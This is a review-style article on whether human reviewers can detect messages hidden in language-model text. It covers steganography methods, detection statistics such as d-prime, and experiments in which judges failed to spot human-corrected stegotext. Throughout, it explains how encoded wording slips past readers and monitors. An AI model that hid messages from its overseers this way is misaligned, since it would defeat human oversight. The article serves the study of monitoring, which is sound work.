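# Can human reviewers tell when a language model's text carries a hidden message?

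## What a hidden payload is and how detection is measured

Steganography hides a message so that only its recipient knows it is there. Cryptography, by contrast, scrambles a message but doesn't hide that it exists. A message can be hidden in a photograph, a sound file or ordinary writing. In linguistic steganography, the writer hides it in the wording by choosing words according to a code that the recipient shares. Language models have made this much more practical because they choose each word from a range of likely candidates, and wherever several would fit, the choice can encode part of the message. People review some of what these models write, so it matters what a reader could notice.

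The field's standard scenario is the prisoners' problem, which Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories posed in 1984. Two prisoners want to plan an escape by letter, but a warden reads each letter and will stop anything that looks like a cipher, so they have to hide the plan in letters that seem innocent. Simmons recalled in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* that the original hidden channel took over some of the bits that authenticate a message and left the visible message unchanged. Later researchers used the same scenario to study secrets hidden in the words themselves. Wilson (2016), in *Hashing, Pooling and Coding*, a doctoral thesis on hiding data in tweets, distinguishes a passive warden, who can only read the letters, from an active one, who may also alter them. A person who reads a model's output and judges whether it carries a hidden message is a passive warden.

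### How wording carries information

*Neural Linguistic Steganography* (Ziegler, Deng and Rush, 2019) illustrates the principle with a text that opens with "Once". In the paper's toy model, the next word is either "upon" or "I", each with probability one half. If sender and recipient treat one word as 0 and the other as 1, the choice conveys one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question. A warden who reads "Once upon" gets no evidence of a hidden message, because half of the innocent texts from the same model begin that way.

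Wilson gives an example with real synonyms, from an early program called T-Lex. The original sentence is "he had a statuette on his mantlepiece". T-Lex has one alternative for "statuette", which is "figurine", and three for "mantlepiece". With the options numbered alphabetically, the first choice carries one bit and the second carries two, so "he had a figurine on his mantel" encodes the bits 001. In general, a choice among n interchangeable options carries log₂ n bits. But the options are not always interchangeable. In another tweet, T-Lex replaced the informal "ta", meaning thanks, with "tantalum", an error that a reader can notice without statistics.

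The hidden information is the payload. A text that carries a payload is a stegotext, and a comparable text without one is a covertext. (Ziegler and colleagues instead use "cover text" for the text that carries the message.) The embedding rate is the number of payload bits per word, per message or per token, a token being the word or piece of a word that a model writes in one step. Rates vary widely. Wilson puts T-Lex at about 0.14 bits per sentence. Wilson's own system hid 4 bits in a tweet, enough to pick out one of sixteen prearranged messages. Ziegler and colleagues compared methods at 1 to 5 bits per word, or 20 to 100 bits in a twenty-word sentence.

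Steganalysis uses statistics or machine learning to detect stegotext, which is text that carries a hidden message. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 such detectors and describes the task as a yes-or-no decision, in which the detector computes a score for a text and classifies it as stegotext if the score passes a threshold. The detector has only that text, without the payload or an innocent original for comparison. A human reader is normally in the same position.

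### Three questions that experiments run together

Experimenters can test whether a text reads naturally, whether a machine wrote it, or whether it carries a payload, but they often test one of these and draw conclusions about another. Shen, Ji and Han (2020), in *Near-imperceptible Neural Linguistic Steganography via Self-Adjusting Arithmetic Coding*, assume that a warden expects fluent text and suspects any text that is not fluent, which treats fluent text as innocent. *A Content-Preserving Secure Linguistic Steganography* (2025) measures imperceptibility by perplexity, a score of how badly a language model predicts a text. Wilson had already complained that designers of these systems were "often conflating language fluency with security".

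This fails because a text can be entirely natural and still carry a bit, as the "Once upon" example shows. In *Zero-shot Generative Linguistic Steganography*, Lin, Luo and colleagues (2024) had a language model write sentences in the style of film reviews at about 2.5 payload bits per word. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, then compared these with sentences from real reviews. It picked the stegotext as the better sentence about as often as the real one (a ratio of 1.05, averaged over three kinds of quality). Yet three automated detectors separated stegotext from covertext with accuracies between 80 and 90 percent.

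Clumsy writing doesn't show that something is hidden either. Wilson chose Twitter partly because innocent tweets contain so many misspellings and odd phrases that one more is little evidence of a hidden message. Bihani and Rayz (2022), in *On Information Hiding in Natural Language Systems*, cite research in which stegotext that looked better to people was easier to detect statistically, and vice versa. Lin and colleagues report that some methods produced text of very low quality on which detectors still scored close to 50 percent, no better than guessing. Conversely, Dai and Cai (2019) argue in *Towards Near-imperceptible Steganographic Text* that several systems known for fluent stegotext don't guarantee statistical concealment. This is probably because a system that keeps to the most probable words writes more smoothly than the model usually does. Researchers measure this kind of difference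 with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. *TI-StegoAlign* (2026) reports text quality and statistical imperceptibility separately, but it computes both automatically, so neither result measures what a reader would think.

Machine authorship is the easiest of these things to mistake for a payload. According to Yan and colleagues, the usual benchmark takes sentences by human writers as covertexts and gives their opening words to a model, which then writes the stegotexts. A detector can do well on this test by recognizing machine prose, without detecting payloads at all. The 80 to 90 percent that Lin and colleagues measured may partly reflect this, since their covertexts came from people. *Anchored Sliding Window* (2026) makes a fairer comparison, using the same model's ordinary answers to the same 500 questions. This comparison is the relevant one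 for someone who reviews a language model's output, because a machine wrote all of the texts and recognizing machine prose does not help to sort them.

### Scoring a judge

A judge reads a mixture of stegotexts and covertexts and calls each one suspicious or innocent. The hit rate is the share of stegotexts the judge calls suspicious, and the false-alarm rate is the share of covertexts they call suspicious. Neither rate means much alone, since a judge who calls everything suspicious has a hit rate of 100 percent.

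Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. If a test contains equal numbers of stegotexts and covertexts, guessing is right 50 percent of the time on average, which is what experimenters usually mean by chance. Outside the laboratory, the numbers are rarely equal. The base rate is the share of texts under review that carry a payload. If it is one in a hundred, a judge who calls every text innocent is right 99 percent of the time but detects no payloads. Yan and colleagues therefore restrict accuracy and related scores to roughly balanced samples. A low base rate also means that most of the texts a fairly good judge calls suspicious can be innocent.

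Psychologists who study perception use a measure that separates a judge's skill from the judge's readiness to accuse. It is called d′ (d-prime):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84 percent lies below one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is roughly 1, and by symmetry z(0.16) is roughly −1. Suppose that three reviewers each read 100 stegotexts and 100 covertexts:

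| Reviewer | Stegotexts called suspicious | Covertexts called suspicious | Accuracy | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50 | 16 | 67% | 0 − (−1) = 1 |
| B | 84 | 50 | 67% | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| C | 90 | 90 | 50% | 0 |

A and B separate the two kinds of text equally well, but B accuses more often. Although C has the highest hit rate of the three, it does no better than chance at telling the two kinds apart. A reviewer with 84 hits and 16 false alarms would have a d′ of about 2. The formula assumes that a reviewer's impressions of the two kinds of text form two bell curves of equal width. It gives no finite value when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, so values from small experiments are rough.

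### What the usual tests can show

Readers can make naturalness judgements by rating each text on a scale for fluency, naturalness or logic. If they also rate covertexts, without knowing which texts are which, the experimenter can see whether the payload made the writing worse, but not whether anyone would have suspected a hidden message. A scale for suspicion would be more informative, because the experimenter could set the cut-off at several points and obtain a hit rate and a false-alarm rate at each.

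Ziegler and colleagues instead showed crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk the context from a news article and asked whether a given sentence was likely to come next. They repeated the test with the real next sentence, an essential comparison because readers may reject real sentences too. A "no" can mean that the sentence gets a fact wrong or strays from the subject. Because the question does not mention hidden messages, the answers show how well stegotext passes as a continuation, not how often readers detect a payload. Ziegler and colleagues also note that a human judge sees one sample at a time, whereas a statistical adversary can collect many.

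Making a judge choose between two texts largely removes the effect of how readily that judge accuses. Guessing is right half the time, and the experimenter can calculate d′ directly from the share of correct picks (it is √2 times z of that share). Lin and colleagues used 10,000 such pairs for each comparison, but their judge was GPT-3.5, and they asked it which sentence was more sensible, more relevant or more engaging. The same design would test detection if human judges had to say which text carried the payload. That test would still be easier than a reviewer's actual job, because a reviewer rarely has an innocent version of the suspect text for comparison.

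Wilson tested payload detection directly with a sorting task. Twenty judges, students and staff at Oxford University, first read 40 innocent tweets from one account. They then read 20 more from the same account and had to pick the 10 that carried a payload, rating their confidence in each pick from 1 to 10. Each judge did this for five accounts. The judges knew roughly how the system worked but had not seen its list of substitutions. Every wrong pick was an innocent tweet, so the task measured false alarms as well as hits. The judges found 515 of the 1,000 stegotexts, where guessing would find about 500, which corresponds to a d′ below 0.1. They had an advantage over a reviewer because they knew that exactly half of the tweets carried a payload, but they also had to pick 10 even when they suspected fewer.

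Results from these designs are not directly comparable. Bihani and Rayz found that some experimenters ask whether a human wrote the text while others ask whether it fits its context, a difference they consider a serious obstacle to comparison. Many papers replace readers with scores from machine translation, which measure how much a text overlaps with a reference text. Bihani and Rayz knew of no study confirming that these scores reflect what people notice in stegotext. Four years later, Yan and colleagues reviewed 95 papers on stegotext written by language models and found that most still had no human evaluation.

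### The reviewer's position

In practice, the question arises when an automated monitor flags a language model's output and a person must decide whether it hides something. One reason to divide the work this way is the volume of text. Wilson's judges needed about 36 seconds per tweet, and with 6,000 new tweets every second, it would take some 600,000 people working eight-hour days to read them all. Wilson describes a partial precedent on the Chinese microblogging site Sina Weibo, where certain keywords delay a post, probably so that someone can check it by hand. But the thesis tests human and automated censors separately and leaves their combination to future work.

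The Weibo case is also easier in that the person checking the post can see the keyword. A monitor for hidden payloads may flag a text because of a slight statistical pattern spread over hundreds of word choices. The reviewer then receives a fluent text known to be machine-written, with no covertext for comparison and often no knowledge of the base rate. To add anything, the reviewer must judge the text more accurately than the flag alone does.

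## How well people recognize ordinary machine-written text

People who rely on human reviewers assume that reviewers have some sense of how machines write. Researchers have often tested this skill on text with no hidden message. Judges read one text or a pair and say whether a person or a machine wrote each. Their accuracy ranges from chance to nearly perfect, and their experience with language models seems to explain more of this variation than any other factor.

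### Readers without special experience

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, gave 780 crowd workers five texts each and asked whether a person or a machine had written each one. The machine texts came from GPT-2 or GPT-3, two early OpenAI models. The workers were right 57.9 percent of the time in the GPT-2 experiments and 49.9 percent in the GPT-3 experiments, where they called nearly two thirds of the texts human. Some workers took formality or spelling mistakes as signs of a person, while others took them as signs of a machine. Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of short training on 1,170 new workers. The best, three practice texts with the answers explained, raised accuracy to about 55 percent.

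More recent work on news text has found much the same. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, collected 2,318 judgements of news fragments from 1,054 people. The machine fragments came from six models, ranging from OpenAI's GPT-4o down to small open models. Participants used three sliders: one from "certainly machine" to "certainly human", one from "certainly fake" to "certainly legitimate", and one for how well they knew the topic. The first two are separate because a single real-or-fake question would mix up who wrote a story with whether it is true.

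On the human-or-machine scale, the average ratings of human and machine fragments differed by 0.04 standard deviations (Cohen's d). For ratings like these, Cohen's d is roughly comparable to d′, so 0.04 is practically no difference. The average ratings of all six models were also close together, between 0.44 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 (machine) to 1 (human).

This evidence is weaker than one would expect from the number of judgements, because about 98 percent of the fragments were machine-written. If the judgements had the same proportions, only about 46 concerned human writing. The reported test statistic would then fit a d of about 0.13 better than 0.04, with a margin of error of roughly 0.3 either way. Both values are small, but the data can't rule out a modest ability to tell human from machine writing. Loth and colleagues mainly wanted to compare the models with each other, and the imbalance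 does little harm to that comparison.

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026 that tested people on text, images or voices. Seventeen of them, with 2,285 participants in total, found no clear evidence that people did better than chance. Six, with 916 participants, reported that people did. Accuracy ranged from 28 to 100 percent, but neither extreme is strong evidence. The 28 percent comes from 20 university language instructors who judged Arabic translations, and it seems to be a hit rate, the share of machine translations they recognized. The 100 percent comes from two poetry critics who each identified a machine-written poem.

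Text was the hardest medium to judge. All three results on voices were reliably above chance, but only 2 of the 24 results on text were. One of those two comes from a study of only 21 participants, who talked with an unseen partner. Participants who knew in advance that the partner might be a machine were right 85 percent of the time, while those who didn't know were right 52 percent of the time. If this difference holds more widely, it is mildly encouraging for reviewers, because they are already on the alert.

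The count of 2 in 24 is probably too pessimistic, however, because Ramos calculated each margin of error from the number of judges, regardless of how many texts they read. Under that rule, a study with two judges can never count as beating chance. This excluded a study in which two judges who rated applicants to a physical therapy programme recognized machine-written personal statements with 97 and 99 percent accuracy. The review also covers only one database and may miss computer science papers, as Ramos acknowledges. The review describes average readers fairly well, but exceptional readers poorly.

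### Warned and unwarned writers

*Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) tests whether warning writers about AI detection makes their work seem more human to readers, not whether readers can recognize machine-written text. Twenty-one people wrote short opinion pieces for and against remote work, with a chatbot available to help. Twelve of them saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse their submission, and nine did not. Then 251 judges made 1,999 comparisons between pieces by warned and unwarned writers who had argued the same side, and each time had to pick the one "written by a human". They picked the warned writer's piece 54.13 percent of the time.

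That figure shows that a warning made writers' text seem slightly more human to the judges, by the equivalent of a d′ of about 0.15. It doesn't measure the judges' accuracy, because most pairs had no right answer. Both groups had the same chatbot, and most writers pasted in its text almost unchanged. On Tabach's overlap score, where 1 means a verbatim copy, the median was 0.98 for unwarned writers and 0.95 for warned ones.

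One warned participant never used the chatbot and wrote both pieces alone, which accidentally provided the nearest thing to a real test of human against machine writing. Judges picked those pieces as human 72 and 76 percent of the time. Without this participant, the figure for warned writers drops to about 52 percent. Tabach found no difference between the groups in sentence length, vocabulary or similar features, and concludes that judges respond to something these measures don't capture. That may be right, since 15 of the 23 warned texts scored above 50 percent, compared with 5 of the 18 unwarned ones. But the 1,999 comparisons reuse the same 41 texts, so a few distinctive writers could account for much of the effect.

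### Learning and tiring within a session

Reviewers read many texts in a row, so practice and fatigue can affect their accuracy. Loth and colleagues report that participants' accuracy improved with practice over the first 15 to 20 fragments and declined with fatigue after about 30, when people increasingly answered "fake".

Both trends are uncertain. Because 98 percent of the fragments were machine-written, a participant who answers "machine" more often over time becomes more accurate without getting better at telling machine text from human text. The reported numbers are also inconsistent. According to the paper, each of the 1,054 participants judged at least five fragments, which would make more than 5,000 judgements, not 2,318.

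Tabach looked for fatigue and found none. Judges chose the unwarned writer's text 46 percent of the time in the early, middle and late parts of their sessions. But they averaged only about eight pairs each, or sixteen short previews, so most probably stopped before the point where a decline might begin. Wilson's judges continued well past that point, checking 100 tweets each for payloads. If the decline is real, tiredness may have contributed to their poor results.

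A Czech experiment gives better evidence on learning. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 people pairs of passages of about 100 words. One passage was the real continuation of a text and the other was GPT-4o's. Some participants, chosen at random, learned the right answer after each of 17 pairs, while the others saw only their overall result at the end. The group with feedback was right 65.1 percent of the time and the other group 55.4 percent. The odds of a correct answer rose by about 5 percent from one pair to the next in the group with feedback, while the other group didn't improve.

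Feedback seems to have worked mainly by correcting false beliefs. People who got no feedback tended to assume that the more readable passage was the human one. They were also wrong more than half the time when they felt most certain, apparently because some consistently followed a mistaken rule. A reviewer looking for hidden messages is likely to be in the same position, because they may never find out which of their verdicts were right unless someone has planted known stegotexts among the outputs.

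### People who know how models write

Some people are extremely good at recognizing machine text, but people who don't use chatbots for writing can do little better than chance. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired freelancers to read English articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and a model wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. Four of the freelancers didn't use chatbots or used them only for things other than writing. On the first 60 articles, these four recognized 56.7 percent of the machine-written articles (the hit rate) and mislabeled about 52 percent of the human-written ones as machine-written (the false-alarm rate), which gives a d′ of about 0.1.

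A fifth freelancer, who edited chatbot text every day, got almost everything right. Russell and colleagues then looked for people with similar working habits and found four more, all of whom did about as well. On the same 60 articles, the five together had a hit rate of 92.7 percent and a false-alarm rate of 3.3 percent, which gives a d′ of about 3.3. Nobody had trained them or told them which answers were wrong. Five people are too few to show how common this ability is, but each went on to judge 300 articles, so luck can't explain their accuracy.

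The later articles included output from other models, paraphrased text, and text from a model instructed to avoid the cues the experts had named. Across all 300 articles, the majority vote of the five experts was wrong about one. Voting helps this much when judges make different mistakes. If each of five judges misses 7 percent of machine-written articles, independently of the others, at least three of them miss the same article only about 0.3 percent of the time. Voting doesn't help if all five are guessing, because the majority is still right only half the time.

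The vote also obscured a sharp drop in one expert's accuracy. This annotator recognized 93 percent of the paraphrased GPT-4o articles but only 17 percent of those by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none of those by o1-pro when it was instructed to avoid the cues. The annotator had treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both. So a single new model can make a person's skill out of date, and the person may not notice.

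The experts mentioned word choice in 53 percent of their explanations, citing words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament". Sentence structure came next, at 36 percent, and included the habit of always listing exactly three things. The experts also mentioned flawless grammar, a lack of originality and quotations in which every speaker sounds the same. One expert noticed that models keep reusing the same names, and 63 percent of the GPT-4o articles did contain an Emily or a Sarah. The inexperienced judges also paid attention to vocabulary, but they distrusted any rare or fancy word. They also wrongly expected people to write more grammatically than machines.

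*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reports similarly high scores in other languages. Nineteen students and researchers in language technology judged almost 9,000 examples in nine languages, with an average accuracy of 87.6 percent. In most tasks, they compared a human-written text with a machine-written one, which is easier than judging a text alone. Even so, accuracy was only 50.7 percent on Vietnamese Wikipedia text, and it was 50.1 percent on Arabic tweets, which the judge saw one at a time. Each of these two results comes from a single annotator, but they suggest that experience helps little when a text is very short or when models imitate its genre well.

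A judge's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are an expert. On a five-point scale, Russell and colleagues' inexperienced judges rated their confidence at 4.03 on average, and the experts rated theirs at 4.39. In the experiments by Clark and colleagues, about half of all answers were "definitely" human or "definitely" machine, whether the text generator was GPT-2 or GPT-3.

### Newer models and automated judges

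Experiments with human judges tend to test older models. *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) is one of the more recent studies. It used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to translate the openings of 15 French, Polish and Japanese novels into English. Fifteen avid readers were each given two of the novels. They read about 8,000 words of the machine translation and the same passage in the published translation, then said which was more likely to be the machine's. They were right in 17 of 30 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 39 to 73 percent. Some readers went wrong by treating dashes as a sign of a machine or by assuming that a machine wouldn't swear. Translation is an unusually hard test because a human author invented the plot and dialogue in both versions.

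The same readers later compared the two versions in passages of about 300 words and preferred the human translation in 522 of 772 comparisons. So they could perceive a difference in quality even though they couldn't reliably identify the machine translation.

On the d′ scale, the gap between experienced judges and everyone else is very large:

| Judges | Result | Approximate d′ |
| --- | --- | --- |
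| Clark and colleagues: untrained, GPT-3 text | 49.9% right | 0 |
| Russell and colleagues: inexperienced | 57% hits, 52% false alarms | 0.1 |
| Milička and colleagues: no feedback | 55.4% of pairs right | 0.2 |
| Ferstler and colleagues: avid readers | 17 of 30 pairs right | 0.2 |
| Milička and colleagues: feedback after each pair | 65.1% of pairs right | 0.5 |
| Russell and colleagues: experienced | 93% hits, 3% false alarms | 3.3 |

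Language models are now better at this task than nearly all of these people. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge single documents without tools or examples. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognized 97 percent of fully machine-written texts and mislabeled only one of 9,687 human texts as machine-written. This performance corresponds to a d′ above 5 and matches that of Pangram, a leading commercial detector. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 correctly named the company behind 98 percent of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. These models also give reasons for their verdicts, which used to be an advantage of human judges.

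Software is also far cheaper than human reviewers. Desai and colleagues put the cost of judging 1,000 documents with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at $27. Russell and colleagues paid each annotator $2 per article, so a five-person vote on 1,000 articles would cost $10,000. A reviewer who can only tell whether a machine wrote a text therefore adds little to what software can already do.

### What makes people suspicious in practice

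Outside experiments, people's reasons for suspecting that a machine wrote a text depend heavily on the setting. For *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) collected 11,882 notices that Wikipedia editors had placed on pages to mark them as AI-generated, and surveyed students in Vermont. The students associated machines with neutral, unemotional writing, whereas the editors associated them with enthusiasm and a promotional tone. The researchers conclude that people often react to whatever seems out of place in a particular kind of text. Three editors placed about 70 percent of the notices, so the Wikipedia data mostly reflect their habits. The study also doesn't check whether the accusations were correct.

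Calling a text AI-generated can also be a way of complaining about its quality. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, examined 863 critical Amazon reviews of bestselling books. Reviewers suspected a machine author in 13 of the 37 reviews of books about generative AI, but in less than 6 percent of reviews in every other category. Some reviewers had concrete evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist. Others used "AI-generated" to mean shallow or formulaic. Similarly, someone given a flagged text could easily take a dull or awkward passage as confirmation of the flag.

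### When a model wrote every text

People wrote half of the texts in these experiments, which gave even the best judges an advantage that a reviewer of model output lacks. If a reviewer as good as Russell and colleagues' experts reads 1,000 outputs from one model, 10 of which carry a payload, the reviewer will correctly recognize about 93 percent of the outputs as machine-written. Those include about 9 of the 10 stegotexts and about 920 of the 990 covertexts. If the reviewer flags every text recognized as machine-written, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate are both about 93 percent, so d′ is 0. About 1 percent of the flagged texts carry a payload, the same share as in all 1,000 outputs. Getting better at recognizing machine style doesn't help, because a reviewer who recognizes it perfectly flags every text.

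*StoryScope* (2026) compared stories by their narrative choices and found that more than 51,000 stories by five models formed a tight cluster, well apart from stories by people.

Someone who has read a lot of a model's ordinary output might still notice if encoding a payload pushes a text away from the model's usual style. None of these experiments tested this. Their judges looked for features that machine texts share, whereas a reviewer looking for a hidden message would have to spot what is odd about one text and discount normal variation between topics and requests. The difficulty depends on how much the encoding changes the wording, which only experiments with stegotext can show.

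## Messages hidden by swapping words in human text

One way to hide a message is to replace some of the words in a text that a person wrote. A poor replacement leaves a visible flaw, so readers should have a better chance of detecting this kind of stegotext than most others. The approach is now somewhat dated. Yan and colleagues, who surveyed 148 methods, describe a shift from editing existing texts to having a language model write new ones from a prompt. But two experiments on word swapping come close to showing what a reader can notice. In one, readers rated wording that a program had damaged. In the other, a person corrected the program's mistakes before the judges saw the text.

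### Lunabel and Neko

Lunabel, a program from the University of California, Davis, hides messages by swapping words in a text. Orgun and Chand (2012) explain in *The Human Attack in Linguistic Steganography* that it keeps all the grammatical words, such as "the" and "of", and replaces only certain content words with others that share grammatical features and some aspects of meaning. They also chose kinds of writing that the general public doesn't expect to understand completely, so that an odd word would attract less attention. They hoped people would find the hidden messages harder to detect than those in earlier attempts.

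Grosvald and Orgun (2012), in *Human- Versus Computer-Generated Text-Based Steganography*, tested how people react to text with swapped words. They argue that most texts never undergo statistical analysis unless a reader first finds something odd about them. This order is the reverse of a monitor flagging a text for a person to check.

One of their texts was about the extinction of the dinosaurs. Lunabel changed "65 million years ago" to "65 million things ago", which is wrong in any context. It also changed "a subject of great debate" to "a characteristic of great debate", which Grosvald and Orgun consider natural in itself and odd only in its context. They thought that better statistics on neighbouring words might prevent some errors of the first kind, but that preventing the second kind would take a program with vast knowledge of the world. Modern language models have largely removed that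 obstacle.

In their other system, Neko, the program supplies a sequence of words and a person writes a text that contains them in that order. Lunabel had forced "universe", "things", "characteristic" and "question" into the dinosaur text. Given the same words, the person using Neko wrote a fluent passage about whether humanity is alone in the cosmos. Grosvald and Orgun also hid the 64-bit message "NekoWins" in a paragraph of fewer than 100 words in their own article. They announced the message in that same paragraph and then explained the code.

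Thirty-one undergraduates took part in the rating experiment. All were native speakers of English, and none knew its purpose. Each student read one natural text, one Lunabel text and one Neko text, in random order. The natural texts were a newspaper article, the piece on dinosaurs and a geological history of Yellowstone National Park. The students rated each text from 1 to 7 for naturalness (whether a competent user of English might have written it) and clarity (whether the author's intention was apparent).

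| Text | Mean naturalness | Mean clarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural | 5.55 | 5.81 |
| Lunabel | 4.58 | 4.90 |
| Neko | 5.42 | 5.29 |

The students found Lunabel's texts significantly less natural (t(30) = 3.32, p < 0.01) and less clear (t(30) = 3.10, p < 0.01) than the originals. Neko's texts didn't differ significantly from the originals in naturalness (t(30) = 0.37) or clarity (t(30) = 1.63).

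The damage was noticeable on average, but a low rating would be weak evidence that a text hid a message. Lunabel's mean of 4.58 is still above the middle of the seven-point scale. The gap of 0.97 points is about 0.7 standard deviations, or a d′ of roughly 0.7. If half the texts carried a payload and a reviewer flagged every text rated below some cutoff, the reviewer would be right about 64 percent of the time at best. This figure is rough because it assumes the ratings follow a bell curve and because the experiment used only three texts of each kind.

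Neko's texts differed from natural text by only 0.13 points in naturalness, but the reported test implies a margin of error of about 0.7 points either way, so they could be nearly as unnatural as Lunabel's. Grosvald and Orgun state that Neko did significantly better than Lunabel, but they report only tests that compare each system with natural text.

Researchers have since used language models to choose the replacements. *Frustratingly Easy Edit-based Linguistic Steganography with a Masked Language Model* (2021) uses a model that fills in blanked-out words. Crowd workers rated its stegotexts from 1 to 5, alongside real texts and texts that a language model had written from scratch. The single scale combined grammar, naturalness and ease of understanding, so a low score is hard to interpret. The payloads also differed, at 6 bits for the edited texts and 45 bits for the generated ones. Raters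 strongly preferred shorter texts, so length could have affected the comparison too. Bihani and Rayz object that automatic scores borrowed from machine translation favour a stegotext as long as the original, although hiding a payload doesn't require this.

### Reactions on internet forums

People who rate texts in an experiment know to look for something. Grosvald and Orgun therefore also posted stegotexts to two busy internet newsgroups, where nobody had a reason to expect them. For each group they invented two users, L, who posted Lunabel texts, and N, who posted Neko texts. In one group, L supported the official point of view and N opposed it; in the other, the roles were reversed. The pair exchanged stegotexts in six discussion threads. The hidden messages confirmed the time of a meeting and offered a prize to anyone who broke the code.

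Most people who replied to L responded to the content, but many remarked on the language, with comments such as "Do you speak English?" Two people suspected that a computer was involved. One guessed that L was using an online translation service, and the other compared the posts to Mad Libs, a game in which players fill the gaps in a story with random nouns, verbs and adjectives. Lunabel works in a similar way, but nobody, including this reader, suggested that the words carried a message. Nobody commented on N's language.

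People who noticed the damage explained it in ordinary ways. Bad English was unremarkable in groups whose members had varied language backgrounds, and a hidden message would have been a strange first guess. A reviewer given a flagged text would suspect a hidden message sooner, but would still need a way to tell signs of one from ordinary mistakes.

The trial gives only a rough idea of how suspicious each kind of text was. It included no comparable user who posted only innocent text, so it is unclear how often ordinary posters attract the same remarks. Grosvald and Orgun also write that Lunabel's posts drew plenty of direct replies while Neko's did not, so the absence of complaints about Neko's language may mean less.

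### A person corrects the wording

CoverTweet, Wilson's system for hiding messages in tweets, combines automatic word swapping with a human editor. It starts with a tweet the sender has written and rewrites it using a large database of paraphrases. The paraphrases come from translated texts. For example, if translators rendered the French word "tapis" as both "carpet" and "rug", the database treats the two English words as interchangeable. The rewriting produces an average of about 3 million versions of a tweet, most of them bad. CoverTweet keeps the versions that carry the right payload and ranks them by probability, and a person picks one that reads well.

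CoverTweet makes many errors for the person to correct. For the tweet "I don't like my hair cut", its first 20 suggestions included phrases such as "haircut cut" and "ai n't likes", which the person could reject in favour of "I don't really like my hair cut". In another case, "i'm going to stay in bed and never ever come out ever again" became "i just wanna stay in bed and never, never come outside ever again" in the version with a payload. When no version was good enough, the person gave up on the tweet. Wilson needed about 50 tweets from each account to obtain 20 usable stegotexts.

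The judges in the sorting task saw only these corrected tweets, mixed with equal numbers of innocent ones from the same ten accounts. Wilson chose innocent tweets that could also have carried the payload, so that judges couldn't succeed just by picking the longer ones. The judges read 40 innocent tweets before choosing, then read another 40 and could change their minds. The extra reading made no significant difference.

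The judges also had a fairly good description of what to look for. They were told that CoverTweet replaced words and phrases with synonyms, changed the order of usernames and hashtags, and left spaces, emoticons and capital letters alone. Most reviewers of a model's output would probably know less about how a suspected message was hidden.

The judges found 515 of the 1,000 stegotexts, and Wilson puts the probability of finding at least that many by guessing at 0.18. That calculation treats the verdicts as independent. But each judge had to pick exactly 10 of 20 tweets, which reduces how much scores vary by chance, and allowing for this lowers the probability to about 0.10. Either way, the result is consistent with guessing. The judges may have had very slight skill, but their true hit rate was probably not above about 55 percent.

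Together with the Lunabel ratings, this suggests that people can notice damaged language but have few clues once another person has repaired it. This seems to be because the editor and the judge rely on the same sense of what sounds right, so the editor has probably already rejected whatever would sound wrong to the judge. The changes that remain are small changes in habit, such as an extra "just" or "really", which are good English.

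However, Wilson never showed the judges uncorrected tweets. Wilson assumes that people would easily spot some of them, such as "if i go thereafter she willingness go", where the original had "then she will go". This is very plausible for such an extreme case, but innocent tweets also contain many strange phrases, and judges might have overlooked some of the milder errors if they had been left uncorrected. The evidence that the correction made the difference therefore comes from comparing two experiments that used different kinds of text and asked different questions.

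Wilson also did all the editing, on tweets by strangers, because paying other people would have cost too much. This could have affected the result in either direction. A stranger may miss a phrase that the account's owner would never use, which would help the judges. A researcher who knows how detection works may choose more carefully than an ordinary sender, which would make the judges' task harder.

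### Confidence and false clues

Wilson compared the judges' confidence ratings with their accuracy and found no link in either of two statistical tests (p = 0.46 and p = 0.62). Acting only on the verdicts the judges felt sure about would therefore have brought no clear improvement.

No judge stood out as an expert either, and the differences between judges were no larger than chance would produce (p = 0.77). By contrast, in Russell and colleagues' tests of ordinary machine-written text, five experienced people were almost always right. But none of Wilson's judges was an expert in computational linguistics or had long practice with CoverTweet's output, so the experiment doesn't show what such practice might achieve.

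Judges' accuracy depended on the account (p = 0.011). One account was significantly harder to judge than the others, which Wilson attributes partly to two innocent tweets that several judges took as clear signs of a hidden message.

One of these tweets belonged to a series of three addressed to the same two people. The account's owner had named them in a different order than in the other two tweets. The judges knew that CoverTweet sometimes rearranged usernames, so the different order looked like proof that it had altered the tweet. The payload was in the third tweet in the series, where CoverTweet had changed "i can't" to "oh, i can't" and left the usernames in their original order.

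The other innocent tweet used both "you" and "u". Judges took the inconsistency as a sign that a program had swapped one for the other, but the account's owner had written both. CoverTweet's paraphrase database doesn't contain this swap.

In both cases, the judges noticed something real but drew a reasonable, wrong conclusion. They knew enough about how the system worked to suspect a tweet, but not enough to check their suspicion. Wilson expects that judges with access to the paraphrase database would do much better, although nobody tested this. They would at least have seen that they were wrong about the tweet with "you" and "u".

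### What software finds in many tweets

Wilson next built an automated detector and gave it the complete paraphrase database, which the judges had not been given. The detector computes 203 numbers for each tweet, including word length, the frequency of common words such as "very", and the probability a language model assigns to the wording. Other measurements show whether paraphrases from the database would make the tweet more probable.

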